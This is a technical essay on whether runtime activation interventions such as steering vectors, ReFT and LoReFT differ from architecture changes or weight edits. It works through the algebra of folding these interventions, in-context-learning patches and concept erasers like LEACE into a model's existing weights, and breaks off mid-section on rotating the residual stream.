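# Are runtime activation interventions architecture changes or a distinct kind of edit?

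## What is changed when someone edits a model's weights, activations or architecture?

A large language model is a neural network, a long series of arithmetic operations that takes in text and returns a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training sets the billions of numbers, called weights, that these operations use. Someone who wants a trained model to behave differently, such as to swear less or translate better, usually trains it further, which changes the weights. With a newer family of methods, researchers leave the weights alone and change the intermediate results, called activations, while the model processes a text. They mostly treat this as a separate kind of edit and call it activation steering or activation engineering. Whether it deserves a separate name is disputed, because any code that changes an activation also adds an operation to the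 network, and engineers already call that an architecture change.

A network with a single step, which multiplies its input x by 3, can illustrate all three terms. The 3 is a weight, a stored number that is the same for every input. For x = 2 the result is 6, and that 6 is an activation, a value computed for that particular input. The architecture is the instruction "multiply by a stored number", whatever the number is. Changing the 3 to a 4 is a weight edit. Keeping the 3 but adding 2 to each result, before anything else uses it, is an activation intervention. Building a network with two steps, "multiply by a stored number" and then "add a stored number", is a change of architecture. If its stored numbers are 3 and 2, the new network computes 3x + 2 on every input, and so does the old network under the intervention. Much of the dispute is about whether this equivalence makes the intervention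 an architecture change or whether it is still a distinct kind of edit.

### One layer of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design but different weights. For each token in the text, the model keeps one vector, a list of numbers. This vector has 1,600 entries in GPT-2-XL, a small model from 2019, and several thousand in larger ones. It starts as the token's embedding, which is stored in a table, and every layer adds something to it. Researchers call the vector the residual stream as it passes through the layers, and its value at a given token and layer a hidden state.

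Adila and Cooper (2025), in *Activation Steering vs. Finetuning*, write out what one layer does to a hidden state h in two lines:

h′ = h + Attention(Norm(h))

output = h′ + MLP(Norm(h′))

Norm rescales the vector to a standard size. Attention moves information between tokens: for each token, it mixes vectors computed from the tokens before it, in varying proportions. The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) works on each token separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a non-linear function, and multiplies by another matrix to restore the original length. Most recent models use a gated variant, W_d(φ(W_g h) ⊙ W_u h), where φ is the non-linear function and ⊙ multiplies two vectors entry by entry. The matrices W_d, W_g and W_u are weights, as are the matrices inside attention. Everything in these formulas that varies with the text (h, h′, the output, the products inside the brackets)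 is an activation.

Both lines begin with a copy of the incoming vector. This copy is the skip connection, which has no weights, and the layer adds new material to it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes each part of a layer as "reading" from the residual stream by multiplying it by one matrix, and "writing" to it by multiplying by another matrix and adding the result. The paper notes that the stream itself "doesn't do any processing". It is the sum of the embedding and everything the layers have added so far, and what one layer adds stays there unless a later layer cancels it.

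The residual stream is a convenient place to intervene because a change made there at layer 8 reaches every later layer. But such a change is hard to classify, because the residual stream has no parameters of its own that someone could have adjusted to get the same effect.

### Steering vectors, adapters, LoRA and ReFT

The simplest intervention is a steering vector, a fixed vector added to the hidden states to shift behaviour. Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Language Models with Activation Engineering*, build one from a pair of prompts. They run the model on "Love" and on "Hate", record the residual stream at the same layer, and subtract one from the other. They multiply the difference by a strength coefficient and add the result to the stream while the model processes an unrelated prompt. With a vector made from "weddings", GPT-2-XL brought up weddings in more than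 90% of its completions at the best layer, against about 2% without it. This method requires no training, though other researchers train their vectors. Braun (2026) defines a steering vector as a learned bias added to the activations at inference time, and reports that its effect varies from sample to sample and is unreliable for many behaviours.

"Bias" is a technical term here for a stored vector that a layer adds to its result, like the 2 in the toy network. A bias is an ordinary weight, but Turner and colleagues call their vectors "virtual bias terms" in the same paper that sorts earlier methods by whether they act on weights or on activations. The terms for the two kinds of edit have therefore overlapped from the start. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) trained one such vector for each layer and left all the original weights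 unchanged. Their work can accurately be described either as steering the activations or as giving the model new bias weights and training only those.

An adapter is a small trainable module that engineers add between or alongside a network's existing components while keeping the original weights frozen. Adding one uncontroversially changes the architecture.

LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes an existing weight matrix W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W. The layer then uses W + BA. If W is 4,096 by 4,096, it holds about 16.8 million numbers. With a rank of 8 (the width of the thin matrices), B and A together hold 65,536. After training, an engineer can compute W + BA once and store the result in place of W, so the network has the same operations as it did before LoRA. Folding, or merging, an edit means rewriting it as new values for the network's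 existing weights without changing the edited network's outputs.

Representation fine-tuning (ReFT) makes the dispute sharpest because it trains interventions much as one would train weights. *ReFT* (2024) defines an intervention as a triple ⟨Φ, P, l⟩, where Φ is a function that maps a hidden state to another vector of the same length, P is a set of token positions, and l is a layer. The model runs as usual up to layer l. The code then replaces the hidden state h with Φ(h) only at the positions in P, and later layers compute from the resulting values. This definition also covers Turner and colleagues' method, for which Φ(h) = h + c·a, where a is the steering vector and c is its strength.

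In ReFT proper, Φ has trained parameters. They are stored numbers, the same for every input, so they are weights by the ordinary definition. The model's *original* weights stay fixed, but the term "activation edit" should not suggest that the method works without weights of its own.

Subspace edits and interchange interventions belong to the same family. A subspace edit changes a hidden state only along a few chosen directions. LoReFT, the best-known version of ReFT, is a subspace edit that trains both the directions and the values that go into them. An interchange intervention takes its replacement values from the same model's run on a different text. For example, a researcher might run the model on "The Colosseum is in", copy part of a hidden state into a run on "The Eiffel Tower is in", and check whether the answer changes from Paris to Rome. If it does, that is some evidence that the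 copied part encodes the location. ReFT grew out of experiments like this one, which researchers designed to find out what a model represents, not to improve it.

### The argument that activation edits are no separate kind

With the terms in place, the argument is short:

1. An intervention computed from activations is a function placed between two layers.
2. A network with a function placed between two layers is a network with another architecture.
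3. So the contrast between activation edits and weight edits is the contrast between a new architecture and retuned weights.

Much of the literature is written as if the two premises were true. For example, in *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts*, Adila, Cooper and colleagues (2026) write steering as h → h + δh and fine-tuning as W → W + δW, and they call the update δh an adapter.

Other researchers also deny that there are two kinds of edit, but they class steering as a weight update rather than an architecture change. *Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) starts from the fact that many steps in a transformer have the form Wh + b, a matrix multiplication plus a bias. Fine-tuning such a step changes W and b, LoRA changes W, and a steering vector v with strength m turns b into b + mv. On this account, steering is a special case of a weight update that changes only the bias. This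 conflicts with the conclusion above, which treats an activation edit as an architecture change and not a weight update. The two accounts can't both be right about the same edit on the same network. In the toy case, the answer depends on whether the network already had a step that adds a stored number. If it did, and the stored number was 0, then adding 2 means changing a weight from 0 to 2. Otherwise, it means adding a new step. So whether an intervention counts as new architecture depends partly on which parameters the network happened to have, which is slightly odd if the distinction is a deep one.

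In *From Weights to Activations*, Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026) instead count steering as a distinct form of adaptation, and insist that the point is "not merely terminological". They describe fine-tuning as reshaping a landscape of possible behaviours, and steering as deflecting the path that a particular run takes through it.

### Three things the conclusion could mean

Stating the conclusion precisely resolves some of this disagreement. Someone who accepts it may mean that the two descriptions give the same outputs, that they give the same computation graph, or that no difference worth naming remains between them.

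For every intervention, there is a network with an added module that returns the same output probabilities on every text. This is true almost by construction, since the module can be Φ together with a rule for which positions it applies to. This doesn't imply that the *original* architecture could also produce those outputs with new values for its existing weights, which would have to be shown case by case. *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning*, a 2026 paper, addresses part of this question by identifying when low-rank fine-tuning shifts the residual stream in the way steering does and when it doesn't. It covers rank-one LoRA updates in a controlled setting with linear attention, a simplified form of the attention described above.

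A computation graph is the list of operations a network performs and the order in which they feed one another. Different graphs can produce the same outputs. For example, x + x always equals 2 · x, but the first is an addition and the second is a multiplication. Elhage and colleagues give a less trivial example. A model without bias terms can always imitate a model with them by using different operations, provided it has an extra dimension that always holds the value 1 and the biases move into the weights that multiply it. But an intervention and a module that use the same Φ at the same place have the same graph. One programmer may write Φ as a hook, which is code that runs whenever a chosen layer finishes, and another may write it into the definition of the model. The same multiplications and additions happen in the same order either way, so the argument seems correct on this point.

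A runtime activation intervention and an architecture change can give a model the same outputs and the same computation graph, and it may still be useful to have separate names for them. Whether a name is worth keeping depends on what people use it for. An optician, for example, has good reason to distinguish a clip-on lens from one ground into the spectacles, even when both bend light identically and the same ray diagram describes them.

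Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) show in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* how much a graph-level description can leave out. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a puzzle with eight possible states. The model reads a series of moves and writes down the state after each one. They then added a vector to the residual stream at the token for the current state, without changing the written text. The vector was confined to 16 directions that they had found to carry part of that state. The model then applied the next move to the *edited* state on 80% of new examples, compared with about 2% for random edits with the same number of directions. A standard steering vector, made by averaging the outputs of certain attention heads, produced the intended next state on 64.3% of new examples.

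Both edits add a vector to the residual stream, so diagrams of their operations would look much the same. Their success rates are also fairly close, though clearly different. But the two added vectors point in quite different directions (their median cosine similarity was 0.254, where 1 would mean the same direction and 0 a right angle), and at most 13.4% of the steering vector's energy, roughly its squared length, lay within the 16 directions that carry the state. Shih and colleagues add that later layers may convert one into the other. Because both are activation edits, the experiment doesn't directly show how activation edits differ from adapters. It does show that someone could know how an edit affects the answers and what operation it adds without knowing whether it changed the state that the model computes from, a distinction interpretability researchers would want a term for.

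The more useful distinction may be whether an edit is kept separate from the base weights, rather than whether it changes weights or activations. Ostermann and colleagues list reversibility as a strength of steering, because switching it off restores the original model. They also say that all non-invasive techniques are easy to reverse and that fine-tuning is hard to reverse. By that test, an adapter or an unmerged LoRA belongs with a steering vector, since each can be stored and switched on and off separately from the base weights. "Separable edit" describes this property better than "activation edit" because it applies whatever the mathematical form of the edit. A steering vector is no longer separable once an engineer folds it into a bias and saves the result over the original file.

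## How does the argument turn an intervention into an added module?

The first step in the argument is to treat an intervention as a function placed between two layers. LoReFT is a good test of this because its function is short enough to rewrite by hand as an ordinary neural network layer.

### LoReFT written as a layer

*ReFT* defines the function as

Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh)

The hidden state h is a column of d numbers. R and W are matrices with r rows and d columns, where r is usually far smaller than d, and b is a column of r numbers. Training the intervention sets the values of R, W and b, so W is not one of the model's own matrices. The rows of R have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, so they define r separate directions in the space of hidden states. Multiplying h by R measures how far h extends along each direction. Multiplying by Rᵀ, R with its rows and columns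 swapped, turns r such measurements back into a vector of d numbers.

Rh gives the current coordinates of h along the chosen directions, and Wh + b gives the coordinates it should have after the edit. The code subtracts the first from the second, turns the difference into a full-length vector and adds it to h. The result has coordinates Wh + b along R's directions and is the same as h at right angles to them.

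Multiplying out the brackets and collecting the terms that contain h gives

Φ(h) = h + RᵀWh − RᵀRh + Rᵀb = (I + Rᵀ(W − R))h + Rᵀb

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged. Once training ends, everything in the outer bracket is a fixed matrix, and Rᵀb is a fixed vector. A step that multiplies its input by a stored matrix and adds a stored vector is an affine layer, one of the most common parts of any neural network. Without the terms Rᵀ(W − R) and Rᵀb, this layer would simply copy its input. The matrix Rᵀ(W − R) has rank at most r, so it can push h along at most r independent directions, however large d is.

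Suppose d = 2 and r = 1. Let R = [1, 0], so that the intervention edits only the first entry of h. Let W = [0, 1] and b = 1, so that the new first entry is the second entry plus 1. For h = (2, 3), the original formula gives Rh = 2 and Wh + b = 4. The difference is 2, and adding it to the first entry gives (4, 3).

For the affine version, W − R = [−1, 1], and both rows of the matrix I + Rᵀ(W − R) are (0, 1). This matrix turns (2, 3) into (3, 3), and adding Rᵀb = (1, 0) gives (4, 3) again. The hidden state (50, 3) also becomes (4, 3) by either calculation, because this edit overwrites the old first entry.

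With d = 4,096 and r = 8, the original formula needs 65,544 stored numbers, while the multiplied-out layer needs about 16.8 million. The smaller figure is only eight more than LoRA needs for one square matrix of that size at the same rank. Nobody would run the multiplied-out layer in practice, but the argument doesn't require it, since the compact version is also a module with stored numbers. The software released with *ReFT* already treats it as a module. The example code wraps a Llama model, attaches a rank-1 LoReFT to the output of layer 19, and prints the number of trainable parameters.

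The rewriting is less natural for the interchange interventions that LoReFT is based on. *ReFT* writes the subspace version as h + Rᵀ(Rs − Rh), where s is the hidden state from the same model's run on another text. LoReFT replaces Rs with the trained expression Wh + b. The interchange formula also expands, to (I − RᵀR)h + RᵀRs, but the added vector RᵀRs isn't stored. The model has to process the second text to produce it, so the "added module" includes a second run of the whole network. The module is still a function placed between two layers, though few engineers would call such an experiment a new architecture.

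### DiReFT, bottleneck adapters and the unified view

DiReFT is a simplified LoReFT that trains faster:

Φ(h) = h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b)

W₁ and W₂ are again matrices with r rows and d columns, but their rows can have any length and any angle. Setting W₂ = R and W₁ = W − R turns this formula into LoReFT. In the worked case, W₁ = [−1, 1] and W₂ = [1, 0], and the result is (4, 3) as before. Any DiReFT edit can also be written as a LoReFT edit, because any W₂ᵀ equals a matrix with orthonormal columns times an r-by-r matrix, and we can multiply W₁ and b by that r-by-r matrix instead. LoReFT and DiReFT can therefore express the same functions.

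Even so, LoReFT and DiReFT don't train equally well. On eight commonsense reasoning tasks, *ReFT* reports an average accuracy of 80.2% for LoReFT and 79.0% for DiReFT on the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, with the same number of trained parameters. The gap was about one point on all four Llama-family models tested. So rewriting an intervention as a layer shows which functions it can represent, but not which one training will find. That also depends on how the formula divides up its parameters.

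DiReFT is close to the best-known kind of adapter. Adila and colleagues credit the bottleneck adapter to Houlsby and colleagues (2019), who inserted small trainable layers into each transformer block. Such an adapter squeezes the vector through a matrix D from d numbers down to r, applies a non-linear function φ, expands the result with another matrix U, and adds it back:

h + Uφ(Dh)

If φ is the identity, this is DiReFT without its bias. Adila and colleagues list the same bottleneck function, with φ included, as one possible form of a steering update. The formula alone is therefore not enough to tell whether it came from a paper on adapters or one on steering.

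*ReFT* runs into this difficulty with RED, an earlier method that multiplies each entry of the hidden state by a trained number and adds a trained bias. The paper writes RED as an intervention but then says it fits better among adapters because it acts at all token positions. That may be a fair reason, but it concerns P, the choice of positions, and Φ looks like a module whether it acts at all positions or only some.

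| Method | Φ(h) | How the added part depends on h |
|---|---|---|
| Steering vector | h + c·a | Not at all |
| RED | s ⊙ h + b | Each entry on itself |
| LoReFT | h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) | Linearly, along at most r directions, plus a constant |
| DiReFT | h + W₂ᵀ(W₁h + b) | Linearly, along at most r directions, plus a constant |
| Bottleneck adapter | h + Uφ(Dh) | Non-linearly, along at most r directions |

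*Towards a Unified View of Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning* (He et al., 2022) had already unified adapters, prefix tuning and LoRA by describing all three as changes to hidden states. An adapter adds Uφ(Dh), as above. LoRA turns Wx into (W + BA)x, so the change is BAx.

Prefix tuning adds trained vectors that attention uses as if they came from extra tokens at the start of the text. Suppose a share λ of a token's attention goes to these vectors, and their weighted average is p. The attention output then changes from o to (1 − λ)o + λp, a difference of λ(p − o).

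Researchers have since applied the same approach to steering. *Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (Bao, Li and colleagues, 2026) measures a steering vector's contribution as Φ(h) − h, a definition modeled on one used for LoRA.

This scheme makes the argument look less novel and less one-sided. He and colleagues use changes in activations to describe several methods that *ReFT* classes as weight-based. If changes to hidden states describe both adapters and LoRA well, one could as easily conclude that these weight edits are activation edits.

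### A stream without weights

A footnote in *ReFT* gives the argument some unexpected support by explaining that LoRA can't apply to the residual stream because the stream is "weightless". LoRA adds BA to an existing matrix, but between one layer and the next the network only copies a vector. The nearest matrix LoRA can change is the one attention uses to write its output into the stream, and the resulting change to the stream depends on what attention has collected, not on h itself. *What is representation finetuning?* (2024), a short introduction to the method, lists weightlessness first among ReFT's differences from older methods.

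ReFT applies a trained function at a point in the model where there is no weight to retune. The ReFT paper rightly gives this as a reason to regard ReFT as something other than a weight method, but it is also a reason to regard ReFT as an architecture change. Anyone who wants a trained function at that point has to supply both the numbers and the operation that uses them, which is what engineers mean by adding a module.

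Copying a vector is the same as multiplying it by I, so LoReFT can be written as LoRA applied to an identity weight matrix in the stream, with B = Rᵀ and A = W − R, plus a trained bias. But this seems a poor reason to classify LoReFT as a weight edit. No model file contains that matrix, and by the same reasoning every network already contains every possible adapter with its output weights set to 0, so no adapter would ever count as new architecture.

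In discussing why the method works, *ReFT* also concedes that the interventions may create new causal pathways through the network, or strengthen or weaken existing ones. The worked case contains a new pathway. An unedited residual stream carries each entry forward separately, so the second entry of h has no influence on the first at that point. After the intervention, the first entry of the output depends only on the second entry of the input. A fixed steering vector doesn't create such a pathway, because it shifts every hidden state by the same amount and leaves the differences between them unchanged.

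The label "added module" is therefore more informative for LoReFT than for a steering vector, although both add an operation. LoReFT can move information to a place where the next layer would not otherwise have received it, while a steering vector only adds a constant. It is unclear how much this matters in a trained model, because later layers mix the entries of h anyway and a new pathway might just be a shorter version of an existing one. The paper leaves tracking these effects to future research.

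### Every weight update is also an activation shift

The relabelling also runs in the opposite direction. If a layer multiplies its input x by W, and training changes W to W + ΔW, then

(W + ΔW)x = Wx + ΔW·x

When a layer's weights change by ΔW, it returns the old activation plus a shift, ΔW·x. In the toy network that multiplies by 3, changing the 3 to a 4 changes the result for x = 2 from 6 to 8. Keeping the 3 and adding x to every result has the same effect. If edits that produce equal outputs count as the same kind of edit, then ordinary fine-tuning is a runtime intervention whose shift depends on the input.

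Adila and colleagues describe the extreme case, a theoretical device they call an oracle. For a given text, they subtract the original model's hidden state from the fine-tuned model's. Adding the difference to the original hidden state reproduces the fine-tuned one exactly, whatever the fine-tuning did to the weights. They don't propose this as a practical method, because computing the difference requires running the fine-tuned model. But it shows that merely calling an edit an activation shift rules out little, since any two networks with hidden states of the same length differ by an activation shift in this sense.

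Anyone who dismisses activation edits as "just" architecture changes would also have to accept that weight edits are "just" activation edits, and the two dismissals can't both be right. Still, the first relabelling is better, because turning LoReFT into a module keeps the same multiplications in the same order. Treating W + ΔW as an activation shift replaces one matrix multiplication with two and an addition, which gives the same output through a different computation graph. LoRA exists in both forms, as two branches during training and as one matrix after merging.

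The definition of a ReFT intervention also poses a problem, because Φ receives only the hidden state it is about to replace, and reproducing a weight update may require more than that. For example, a step that adds two inputs with weights of 1 and 1 gives 5 for both (2, 3) and (3, 2). If the first weight changes to 2, the results become 7 and 8. A function that receives only the 5 cannot return 7 in one case and 8 in the other, so it would also need the inputs. The claim that every weight update is an activation intervention is therefore true only if interventions may read activations other than the one they change, which ⟨Φ, P, l⟩ does not allow.

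### Is a prompt a weight edit?

Language models can pick up a new task from a few examples in the prompt, an ability that researchers call in-context learning. The examples affect the model's activations but leave its stored weights unchanged. Still, in-context learning looks enough like training that several groups have tried to describe it as an implicit change of weights. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) gives an exact formula for such a change.

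They consider an attention layer followed by an MLP. Let a be what attention produces for some token x when the prompt is absent, and let a + δ be what it produces for the same token when the prompt is present. The prompt can affect the MLP's work on that token only through δ. Let W be the first matrix in the MLP, and change it by

ΔW = (Wδ)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where ‖a‖² is the squared length of a. Multiplying the new matrix by the old input a gives

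(W + ΔW)a = Wa + Wδ(aᵀa)/‖a‖² = Wa + Wδ = W(a + δ)

because aᵀa is the squared length of a and cancels. This is exactly what the original matrix would have produced *with* the prompt. Every later step of the MLP receives the same numbers, so the output is the same too. The update is a column vector times a row vector, which makes it a matrix of rank 1.

For example, let W be the 2-by-2 identity matrix and a = (1, 0), and suppose the prompt changes attention's output to (1, 2). Then δ = (0, 2), and ΔW has the rows (0, 0) and (2, 0). The patched matrix turns (1, 0) into (1, 2) without any prompt.

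The theorem requires only that the vector a is not zero and that the layer after attention begins with a matrix multiplication. Many other matrices would do the same job, but Dherin and colleagues single theirs out as the smallest, measured by the sum of its squared entries. The formula holds however attention works, even if a recurrent network replaces it, and whatever the prompt contains. It also holds for an untrained network with random weights, which can't have learned anything from its prompt, so the formula alone is not evidence that in-context learning works like training.

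The authors do offer separate evidence for that. In small transformers that predict linear functions from examples, the implicit updates pointed in much the same direction as updates from fine-tuning on those examples and reduced the error similarly. The authors also show that the sequence of updates, as the prompt grows token by token, has the form of gradient descent, the standard training procedure, but they note that any sequence of additive updates can take that form. The comparison with fine-tuning is more persuasive than the algebra, though it comes from a much simpler task than language.

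Real transformers have skip connections, which carry a copy of the vector around the MLP. That copy also carries the prompt's influence, and changing W cannot affect it. Dherin and colleagues therefore need a second patch, which adds δ to the bias at the end of the MLP. They compare the rank-1 matrix to the edits other researchers use to rewrite a single fact in a model, and the bias patch to a steering vector. On this account, a prompt amounts to both a weight edit and a steering vector at every layer.

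Two later papers bring the formula closer to the models people use. Innocenti and Achour (2025), in *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, extend it to every token position and to the standard arrangement of normalisation steps, and get a different update for each position. Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, cover models such as Gemma and Llama, which have no bias at the end of the MLP. A patch to a stored scaling vector can serve in place of a bias in Gemma, and a rank-1 patch to the MLP's last matrix can do the same in Llama.

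Goldwaser and colleagues tested this on Gemma 3 with a prompt that asked for a Martian weather forecast from a slightly annoyed robot. They removed the prompt, patched the weights and compared the patched model's next-token choices with those of the prompted model. The choices agreed at every step in 32-bit arithmetic and 87.5% of the time in a less precise 16-bit format. A more numerically stable version of the patch raised the 16-bit figure to 100%.

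The procedure behind the test is less impressive as a weight edit. To compute the patches, Goldwaser and colleagues first run the model with the prompt and record each layer's output. They then work out which weights would have produced the same outputs without the prompt. They repeat this for every new token, because a patch for one token is generally wrong for the next. In the 2-by-2 example, if attention produces (0, 1) for a token, the patched matrix leaves that vector unchanged, whatever effect the prompt would have had.

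The entries of ΔW depend on the prompt and the current token, so they fit the definition of activations much better than that of weights. Dherin and colleagues call their updates implicit for a related reason: the patched computation "is never performed on the hardware". The prompted and patched models produce the same outputs through different computation graphs, whereas LoReFT and its module share both outputs and graph, and their stored numbers do not change from one token to the next. One can therefore accept the argument about LoReFT without having to call a prompt a weight edit.

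Using a single patch for all tokens can turn a prompt into a weight edit in the ordinary sense, but the equality then generally no longer holds. *Transmuting prompts into weights* (2025) describes such a "thought patch", whose vector part is the average of the vectors for a set of example tokens and whose matrix part is the matrix with the smallest total error over the same examples. Dherin and colleagues tried a similar patch on a one-layer transformer for linear regression, fitting it to between 1 and 100 example queries and testing it on 100 others. The error on new queries fell as the number of examples grew, but the patch remained an approximation.

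They also cite a proof by Chen and colleagues (2024), who asked whether the attention weights of a transformer with a simplified, linearised form of attention could absorb a prompt exactly. The weights can't do this in the standard design. Chen and colleagues got an exact conversion only after giving the attention layers extra bias terms, so they had to change the architecture before they could store the prompt as weights.

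## Which interventions can be absorbed into the weights a model already has?

Chen and colleagues had to add bias terms to a network before they could store a prompt in it exactly. Some activation interventions are easier to store because they fit into weights the model already has. *Why Are LLMs Confidently Wrong?* (2026) describes one that targets overconfident errors. In an attention step, several heads process the text in parallel, and an output matrix combines their results. The method multiplies the results of a few chosen heads by 0, using the same heads for every input. Each head's result goes through its own block of columns in the output matrix, so setting those columns to 0 gives the same outputs with the original architecture and no intervention, although the paper presents the method as an alternative to "modifying model parameters".

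This is a problem for the argument that activation edits are architecture changes. When the masking runs as a hook, it adds an operation, and both premises of the argument are true of that network. But the version with the masking saved into its weights computes the same function and differs from the original only in those weights. So the distinction between activation edits and weight edits is not the same as the distinction between new architecture and retuned weights. How much this matters depends on how many other interventions can be folded into the weights in the same way. Derivations without a named source are original to this text, and "exact" means exact apart from rounding by the computer.

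### A constant vector at every token

Suppose an engineer adds the same vector v to the residual stream after layer 8, at every token. The last component to write to the stream before that point is the layer's MLP. Its final step computes Wx + b, where x is the MLP's intermediate result, and adds this to the incoming vector h′. With the intervention, the stream contains

h′ + (Wx + b) + v = h′ + Wx + (b + v)

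so storing b + v in place of b has the same effect. Every later layer receives the same hidden states in both versions.

Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, applied this to a working method. They trained a linear classifier on each attention head's output to find those that separate true from false answers to TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions about common misconceptions. They then shifted the output of the best heads (48 in LLaMA-7B) along a "truthful" direction for every token the model generated. In Alpaca, a LLaMA model trained to follow instructions, the shift raised a combined score for truthfulness and informativeness from 32.5% to 65.1%.

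If s is the shift for one head, z is the head's result and Q is its block of the output matrix, then Q(z + s) = Qz + Qs. The extra term Qs doesn't depend on the text, so the extra terms from all the shifted heads in a layer add up to one constant vector. Li and colleagues point out that an engineer can write this vector into the bias of the output matrix before inference, and they released a LLaMA2-7B model edited in this way.

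Their formula sets the bias equal to the constant vector instead of adding the vector to the existing bias, which is correct only if the old bias was 0 or missing. Goldwaser and colleagues had to deal with Gemma and Llama, whose MLPs have no bias at the end. Storing v there requires a new parameter and an extra addition. The addition is small, but it is the same change as giving the toy network a step that adds a stored number, so it counts as new architecture. Xu and colleagues describe steering as a change from b to b + mv, and one of the two models in their experiments is Gemma-2-9B. For a model without b, their formula creates a new bias.

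A model without biases can still absorb a constant vector in its embedding table. Adding v to every row of the table adds v to the stream at every token before the first layer. Some models also use this table to score possible next tokens, and they would need a second, unedited copy for that. Editing the table doesn't work for a vector that enters after layer 8, because layers 1 to 8 would receive it too.

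A LessWrong tutorial, *implementing activation steering*, folds the vector forwards instead. If the next step computes Wh + b, then

W(h + v) + b = Wh + (Wv + b)

and the new bias is Wv + b. The tutorial says that this is generally impossible for the residual stream. For the forward route that is right, since the skip connection carries v past the next step, and normalisation comes between v and the matrix. Folding v backwards, into the bias of the component that wrote last, avoids both problems. The forward route is still useful for a vector that someone adds just after normalisation.

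### Removing a direction

Many interventions remove something from a hidden state. Let d be a vector of length 1 that points in the direction to be removed (d no longer stands for the number of entries). The product dᵀy measures how far a vector y extends along d, and subtracting that much of d gives

y − d(dᵀy) = (I − ddᵀ)y

If y is the output of a matrix, so that y = Wx, the edited output is (I − ddᵀ)Wx. An engineer can compute

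W′ = (I − ddᵀ)W

once and store it in place of W. If the step also has a bias, multiplying the bias by (I − ddᵀ) completes the fold. This is exact for every input and doesn't require the model to have any biases.

Removing a direction from the residual stream is harder because many components write to the stream, and some of them use what earlier ones wrote. Leaving out normalisation for now, suppose the direction is d = (1, 0), a token's embedding is (2, 3), and a layer adds the first entry of the stream to the second. The unedited stream goes from (2, 3) to (2, 5). A single projection after the layer sets the first entry to 0 and gives (0, 5). If an engineer builds the projection into the weights instead, the embedding becomes (0, 3), the layer adds 0, and the result is still (0, 3). The results differ because, in the runtime version, the layer uses the first entry before the projection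 removes it.

The match is exact if the intervention projects after *every* write, including the embedding. A stream h that has already lost its component along d satisfies

(I − ddᵀ)(h + w) = h + (I − ddᵀ)w

for any new write w. Projecting the whole stream again is therefore the same as projecting only the new write, which W′ does automatically. In the example, projecting after the embedding and again after the layer also gives (0, 3). Normalisation doesn't interfere, because it receives the same vectors in both versions.

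*SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento and colleagues, 2024) folds into the weights a projection of this kind that many models already contain. LayerNorm, an older form of normalisation, subtracts the mean of a vector's entries before rescaling it. Subtracting the mean projects out the direction in which all entries are equal. LayerNorm does this each time a component reads from the stream. *SliceGPT* instead multiplies every output matrix by the projection, subtracts the mean from the embeddings, and drops the subtraction from LayerNorm. The network's outputs stay the same. This moves an operation from the architecture into the weights, so the boundary between the two can shift even without an intervention.

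### Concept erasure

Researchers often remove directions to stop a model from using some concept, such as a person's gender. *LEACE* (2023) gives a formula for the smallest edit after which no linear classifier can predict the concept better than one that always makes the same guess. The paper proves that this happens exactly when the average hidden state is the same for every class, such as men and women.

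LEACE has the form

r(x) = Px + c, with c = μ − Pμ

where μ is the average of all the vectors and P is a fixed matrix. To find P, the method rescales the data so that they vary equally in all directions, projects out the directions that correlate with the concept, and undoes the rescaling. *MidSteer* (2026) proves that a common form of steering, used to erase a concept, is the special case in which the data have mean 0 and already vary equally and independently in all directions. The rescaling then does nothing, and for a concept with two classes P is just I − ddᵀ, where d points from one class average to the other.

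In general, P is an *oblique* projection, which means it doesn't move vectors at right angles to the subspace they end up in. Suppose hidden states have two entries with mean 0, and biographies of men and women differ on average only in the first. Suppose the best linear prediction of the first entry from the second is half the second. LEACE then replaces the first entry with this prediction. It turns (2, 3) into (1.5, 3), and applying it again leaves (1.5, 3) unchanged. The projection I − ddᵀ would give (0, 3). Both remove the difference between the averages, but LEACE keeps the part of the first entry that can be predicted from the second.

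Folding LEACE into a single matrix works as before. If the matrix computes Wx + b, the new weights are PW and the new bias is Pb + c. An eraser can also go into the matrix that reads its output. If that matrix is M, then

M(Px + c) = (MP)x + Mc

so M becomes MP, and Mc joins its bias.

The second route suits *concept scrubbing*, the procedure that *LEACE* uses to erase a concept throughout a language model. It applies an eraser at the input of every transformer block, immediately after normalisation, so no other normalisation comes between the eraser and the matrices that use its output. Each layer gets its own P and c, because erasing at one layer changes the hidden states at the next. The skip connection carries the unerased vector onwards with or without folding, so all the erasers fold exactly if the matrices that use their output have biases. The edit can have a large effect. Erasing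 parts of speech (noun, verb and so on) from LLaMA 7B raised its prediction error from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing equally many random directions left it at 0.69.

If the same erasers were applied to the residual stream itself, they generally could not be folded into the existing weights. Layer 9's eraser would also change what the embedding and layers 1 to 8 had written, after those layers had used it. Building layer 9's P into the earlier weights would change what those layers compute. Concept scrubbing can be folded into the weights because of where its erasers act, so the formula for r(x) alone is not enough to predict that it can.

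Folding the eraser into M doesn't make the erasure more thorough. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that non-linear predictors may still recover a concept after LEACE. After folding, even a linear classifier can recover the concept from the input to the new matrix, which is still the unerased x. The folded and unfolded versions match only from the output of MP onwards, where a non-linear predictor could recover the same information from either.

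### Stretching or rotating the stream

Other interventions multiply the whole hidden state by a matrix A, once, at one layer. Suppose A has an inverse, A⁻¹, and there is again no normalisation. The last component to write to the residual stream before the edit can't generally absorb A, because A also acts on everything already in the stream. Adila and colleagues give an extreme case. If the last matrix of an MLP is 0, the MLP's output is 0 for every text, so an edit computed from that output alone can only be a constant vector, whereas an edit computed after the skip connection can still vary with the text.

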